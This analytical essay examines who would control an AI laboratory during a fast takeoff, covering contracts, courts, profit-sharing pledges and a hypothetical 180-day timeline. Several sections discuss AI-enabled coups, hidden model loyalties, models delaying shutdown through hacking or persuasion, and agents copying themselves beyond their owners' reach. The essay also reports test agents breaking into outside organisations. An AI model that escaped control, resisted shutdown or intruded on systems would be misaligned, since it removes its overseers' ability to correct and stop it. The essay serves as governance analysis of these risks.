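But improvements matter enormously in AI, including in safety. A state laboratory that gave its researchers a quarter of the gain would probably lose them to private competitors. The United States has a compromise for nuclear weapons, in which the government owns the laboratories and contractors run them. A similar arrangement for AI might keep more of the researchers, but officials would still decide what the product is for.

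The dispute with Anthropic raises a more basic objection. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assume that the supplier wants to lower quality and the government wants to protect it. In 2026 Anthropic argued that its model was not reliable enough for certain uses, and the government wanted the restriction on those uses removed. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, nobody outside the government could have refused. Besley and Ghatak argue that the party that cares most about the outcome should own the project, and it is not obvious that a defence ministry cares most about limits on surveillance. Lin's finding that officials retaliated against a critic is also relevant to the theory's warning about political favours, although it comes from one episode under one administration.

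The D.C. Circuit's decision may discourage safety work, as seventeen former national security officials argued in a filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If any safeguard that the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion, companies will hesitate to build safeguards. In the example, the private laboratory spends 7 on a better method from which it expects 10. It would not develop the method if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance that its customer would reject it and pay nothing. The government can fairly answer that it should not have to buy a product that may refuse an order in battle. The Pentagon could have met that concern by leaving, with much less harm to other companies' incentives.

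On this evidence, the case for state inspection of laboratories is stronger than the case for state ownership. Inspection deals with hidden shortcuts, the main reason for state ownership, and preserves the researchers' rewards and the supplier's right to refuse.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 moves slightly in that direction. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it is voluntary. The companies agree to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for them. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

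Owners therefore keep nearly all their discretion. A company that trained a dangerous model or dismissed its auditor would break a promise but no law, and would keep all its rights over its weights. Auditors might still produce evidence that outsiders can check. A government could then base a contract or regulation on something that previously only the laboratory's staff could judge, such as whether they had finished testing a model before using it. The usefulness of the audits would depend on who chooses the auditors and who reads their reports.

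On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment alone does not give Clayton authority over a company's models. He would have to use powers the government already has, such as purchasing rules, export licences and the Defense Production Act, or ask Congress for new ones. Anthropic's case shows how much power the purchasing rules give the government. Under the September ruling, a secretary who reasonably fears that a supplier's restrictions endanger national security can exclude the supplier from the department's work without proving bad intent. The government does not promise in the accord to use that power sparingly.

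## Whether legal ownership would decide in a fast takeoff

Customers, regulators, trustees and suppliers need time to use their powers over a laboratory. An example with specific dates shows which of those powers they could use in the first six months of a takeoff.

### The first 180 days

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 Anthropic's models begin to choose, run and judge their own experiments without people directing them. The company then makes as much progress each month as it made in all of 2025, and every published agreement stays in force. This pace is hypothetical; METR's best estimate of Anthropic's actual speedup in the autumn was about twofold.

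On day 1, 2 December, Anthropic has the legal right to decide almost everything. Amodei can continue the research or stop it without asking the trustees, and no published contract entitles a customer or investor to see the new model. The large suppliers cannot withdraw their chips, because the SpaceX agreements are still in their initial periods and those with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable. Staff can resign, and Anthropic can dismiss them. In practice, a much smaller group has control: the people who can start and stop the research agents and change the software that monitors them. The directors can overrule that group only if somebody tells them what has happened. SpaceX could breach its contract and lock Anthropic out of the machines it supplies, but it doesn't yet know that it has a reason to.

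By day 30, 31 December, Anthropic has made progress that would have taken a year at the old pace. Its suppliers' rights have not changed. The trust has had time to replace its four directors, and the directors have had time to dismiss Amodei. The Commerce Department could have sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before moving the weights abroad. The position of the staff has changed most. If the researchers had left together on day 1, the models might have stalled, but a threat to leave, like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023, would now be much weaker. The exceptions are the few people who can tell whether the models are doing what Anthropic wants. The directors need them more than before.

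By day 90, 1 March 2027, SpaceX has its first lawful chance to give notice, because the initial period of one agreement ended in January and that of the other ends during March. Both contracts are with SpaceX.AI, formerly xAI, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains, so Anthropic is renting from a laboratory that is falling behind in the takeoff. SpaceX would probably ask for more rent before giving notice, and Anthropic would find the threat of notice credible.

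Day 180 is 30 May. The first agreement may have ended by then, and the second could end that day at the earliest. At the full rate the two cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's expected payments under longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. SpaceX could lawfully remove a little under half of Anthropic's compute, measured by spending, but a smaller share of its actual capacity, since short-term compute costs more. But Anthropic would have had six months before it lost the last of those chips, and would have made about six years of progress at the old pace in that time. Its models might have found ways to do the same research with fewer chips, which would make the loss easier to bear but also make each chip more valuable to whoever had it.

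If the laboratory were OpenAI, Microsoft could lawfully run every OpenAI model it had already received throughout the 180 days. It might have no claim to a model that OpenAI used only for its own research, which is probably the kind that would matter most. OpenAI's foundation could replace the company's directors on day 1, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

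### How long courts and regulators took

Recent disputes give some idea of how quickly anyone could enforce these rights. The table shows how long each step took and how much a laboratory could do in that time. The times run from Hegseth's announcement of 27 February 2026 for the Anthropic cases, Microsoft's announcement for Inflection, and OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general for the new director.

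| Step | Days | Progress at the old pace, if research is twice as fast | Progress at the old pace, if research is twelve times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Lin suspends the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | 27 | 2 months | 11 months |
| The CMA clears Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff | 169 | 11 months | 5.6 years |
| Judge Lin gives her final ruling | 181 | 12 months | 6 years |
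| The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation | 210 | 14 months | 7 years |
| OpenAI's foundation adds a director who is not on the company's board | 317 | 21 months | 10 years |

The foundation partly chose the timing in the last case, because the memorandum gave it a year and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. Courts can also act faster than any of these figures suggest, since a judge can issue a temporary order within days if somebody shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Anthropic obtained Lin's first order in under a month partly because Hegseth had attacked the company in public. But a supplier or trustee who did not know that a takeoff had begun would have no case to bring to a judge.

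A slow legal remedy can still deter a breach of contract. SpaceX might keep Anthropic's machines running because it expects that shutting them off would mean paying damages in two years. That works as long as the damages are large compared with what SpaceX would gain from the breach, and both companies expect courts to still matter by then. A takeoff could weaken both conditions. A court would also struggle to set damages for six months without chips when the value of a month's access had changed so much.

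### Whoever runs the weights

Property-rights theory assumes that ownership is enforced. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make this explicit by modelling assets as "excludable", meaning that each asset belongs to exactly one party and nobody else can use it. The finance columnist Matt Levine made the same assumption in a 2023 joke, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says goodbye to them. The investors wail, but they "had no legal recourse". In the joke, the investors obey the contract and OpenAI's managers obey the non-profit's board, although either side might have been able to do otherwise.

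Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, give the main reason to doubt that managers would obey. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that can do the helpers' work would remove this check. The paper describes three ways this could happen: the systems might be openly loyal to the institution's leader, somebody might have given them a hidden loyalty, or a small group might have sole access to the strongest ones. The paper is about the overthrow of governments, but the argument applies more easily to a company. A chief executive who tries to keep control after the directors dismiss him needs somebody to keep the models running. In 2023 OpenAI's staff decided whose instructions counted. If the models can run themselves, whoever has the passwords may not need the staff's agreement.

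Chips, power and buildings are hard to hide and impossible to move quickly. A thief could carry a large model's weights out of a building, but would need a data centre to run enough copies to matter. Colossus 1, for example, is at a known address in Memphis, where the police could enter it and the electricity company could disconnect it. Better software would not change that in the first weeks of a takeoff. Even models that did all of a laboratory's research would still need people or machines to guard the data centre, and a takeoff in software does not immediately produce robots.

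Whether a shutdown order would work depends mostly on how much time officials have and what they know. Models might become good at breaking into computer systems, or at persuading officials, long before anybody built an army of machines, and either skill could delay an order to switch off the power. Anthropic's compute is also spread over several suppliers' sites, so a judge's order to one of them would stop only part of the work. By the time officials agreed on a shutdown, hospitals and banks might depend on the models so much that it would do serious harm. Officials could tell from a site's power use that it was busy, but not what its chips were doing, so someone inside would have to tell them that anything was wrong.

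Even if the reply is right, the legal owner might not win. Police act for the state, and a government that could switch off a laboratory might set its own terms before returning it to its directors. Truman returned the steel mills in 1952 because he accepted the Supreme Court's ruling, although he had the means to keep them. Ownership would decide who controlled the laboratory in a takeoff only if the engineers, suppliers or officials with physical control still accepted court rulings.

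### When the asset does not obey

The theory also assumes that an asset does what its owner decides, but in 2026 this assumption failed at two laboratories. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

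OpenAI owned the weights throughout and could stop the agents once it knew about them, so it lost control for days and then regained it. It might not have regained control if the agents had copied themselves to machines elsewhere. OpenAI would still have owned the copies, but software cannot be sued, so it would have had to find out who ran the machines and persuade that person to turn them off, or get a court to order it. A copy still needs chips that belong to someone, so the argument about buildings and power also applies here, but less strongly, because a few copies could run on a small number of rented chips among millions.

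A system that can withhold or redirect its work is closer to a member of staff than to a machine. In the earlier example, the staff lost their third of the proceeds to the owner and the compute supplier once the model could do their work. If an engineer had secretly trained the model to obey her, she could stop the research at any time and so claim that third. The owner and the supplier would not know about her control until she used it. If the model pursued aims of its own, nobody would receive the third, and the owner could not count on any bargain to get the work done.

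These two dangers may be connected. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves. That person would have to trust the systems with the task and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. An engineer or chief executive who used the models to ignore the law might therefore have actual control only briefly.

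### Sharing the profits in advance

Because so much depends on what people accept at the time, several proposals try to settle the matter beforehand. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to giving away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The obligation works like an income tax, with rates that depend on profits as a share of gross world product.

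| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. Under the promise they propose, it would owe about $488 billion a year. If a company in 2019 had a one in a hundred chance of reaching that point, the promise would have cost it about $650 million in expected present value, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that directors could lawfully sign, because American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company makes the promise. They compare the promise with the options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. Those options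 brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them.

Accountants could judge whether this trigger has been met, which is a great advantage over a trigger based on AGI. But in a takeoff it would probably be met late. If the world economy is worth about $120 trillion a year, a laboratory owes nothing until its annual profits pass $120 billion, and Anthropic's entire annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is well below that. Like the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, the trigger would not cover a model used only for research inside the laboratory. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies will avoid the obligation through loopholes or accounting, and they leave monitoring and enforcement for later work. The clause would move money, but the owner would keep the right to decide how the weights are used.

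Legal ownership could still influence how the owner behaves before a takeoff. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that race for a breakthrough and can pledge part of the prize. The pledge makes winning less valuable, so companies have less reason to take risks to win. Suppose a laboratory could raise its chance of winning a prize of 100 by 20 percentage points if it cut its safety work, at a cost to itself of 12. It would cut the work, because the expected gain is 20. If it had pledged half of the prize to causes it didn't value, the gain would be only 10 and it would not cut the work. If it valued a donated dollar half as much as a dollar kept, the gain would be 15 and it would cut the work. The more a laboratory values the causes, the more willing it is to sign the pledge, but the less the pledge restrains it.

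OpenAI capped investors' profits in the company it set up in 2019. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the non-profit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. In late 2024 new investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted into a company without such caps, and OpenAI converted a year later. The general public would have benefited from the cap but was not a party to it. Only the attorneys general could represent the public, and they accepted other safeguards in place of the cap.

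### Promising to stop and help

OpenAI's charter makes a more ambitious promise, about effort instead of money. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Case-by-case agreements would set the details, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

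In the hypothetical, OpenAI would have to apply this promise to Anthropic some time after 1 December. It would first need to learn what was happening inside a competitor that shares little of its evidence, and then decide that Anthropic was value-aligned. OpenAI is in effect the only judge the charter provides for. No court could easily check a probability, and the charter names nobody who could enforce the promise. OpenAI describes its primary duty as one to humanity, which cannot sue. Antitrust law might also obstruct an agreement between two competitors that one of them will stop competing.

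OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival project matters most in a close race, which is also when it is hardest to keep. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to OpenAI and that staying in the race costs it 20. If it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, it saves 10 by stopping, but if it has a 45 per cent chance, it gives up 25 unless the other project offers it something in return. The charter's typical trigger requires only that the rival have a better-than-even chance of success, so OpenAI could be close behind when the promise applies.

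OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer project may no longer stand. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (2026), that leaves it out. He instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further, but doesn't say what would trigger them. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and Altman did not explicitly withdraw it. If OpenAI had to decide quickly, it could cite whichever text suited it.

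### Control that moves on a measured trigger

The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025 and abandoned six months later came closest to moving rights when AI reached a measured level. Anthropic's founders' share moves control on an event that anyone can measure, the departure of founders, but that event is unrelated to what the models can do.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who judges it | Who could enforce it | What moves |
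|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Accountants | Not settled in the proposal | Money |
| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival comes close to AGI | OpenAI | Nobody named | OpenAI's research effort |
| Microsoft–OpenAI panel, 2025–26 | AGI, once OpenAI declared it | Independent experts | The two companies, in court | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research |
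| Anthropic's founders' share | Fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days | Anyone with the staff list | Shareholders and directors, in court | 50.1% of general votes |

The two triggers in the table that concern AI capabilities both need evidence from inside a laboratory. Rival laboratories could in principle supply it, because they have the expertise to test each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated such an arrangement and got as far as drafting contracts before they dropped it. The outside evaluators that both companies have since promised to admit could supply the evidence instead, if they may report to someone other than the managers.

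A clause could also depend on how the chips are used instead of how capable the models are. Suppose Anthropic and SpaceX agreed that the notice SpaceX must give to end the rental would lengthen from 90 days to a year whenever most of the rented chips were doing internal research instead of serving customers. SpaceX could estimate this from network traffic and power use without seeing the weights. An ordinary training run produces much the same readings, so the clause would sometimes take effect by mistake. That would matter little to SpaceX in ordinary times, when it has no wish to end the rental. In a takeoff, Anthropic would have the longer notice it needed without anyone having to rule on whether a takeoff had begun.

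SpaceX could still break such a clause by shutting Anthropic out. But everyone involved would see the breach the same day, and a judge could order SpaceX to restore access without ruling on any question about AI. The two companies would have to agree on the clause while both thought a takeoff unlikely, because once one looked likely, SpaceX would charge Anthropic most of what the clause was worth.
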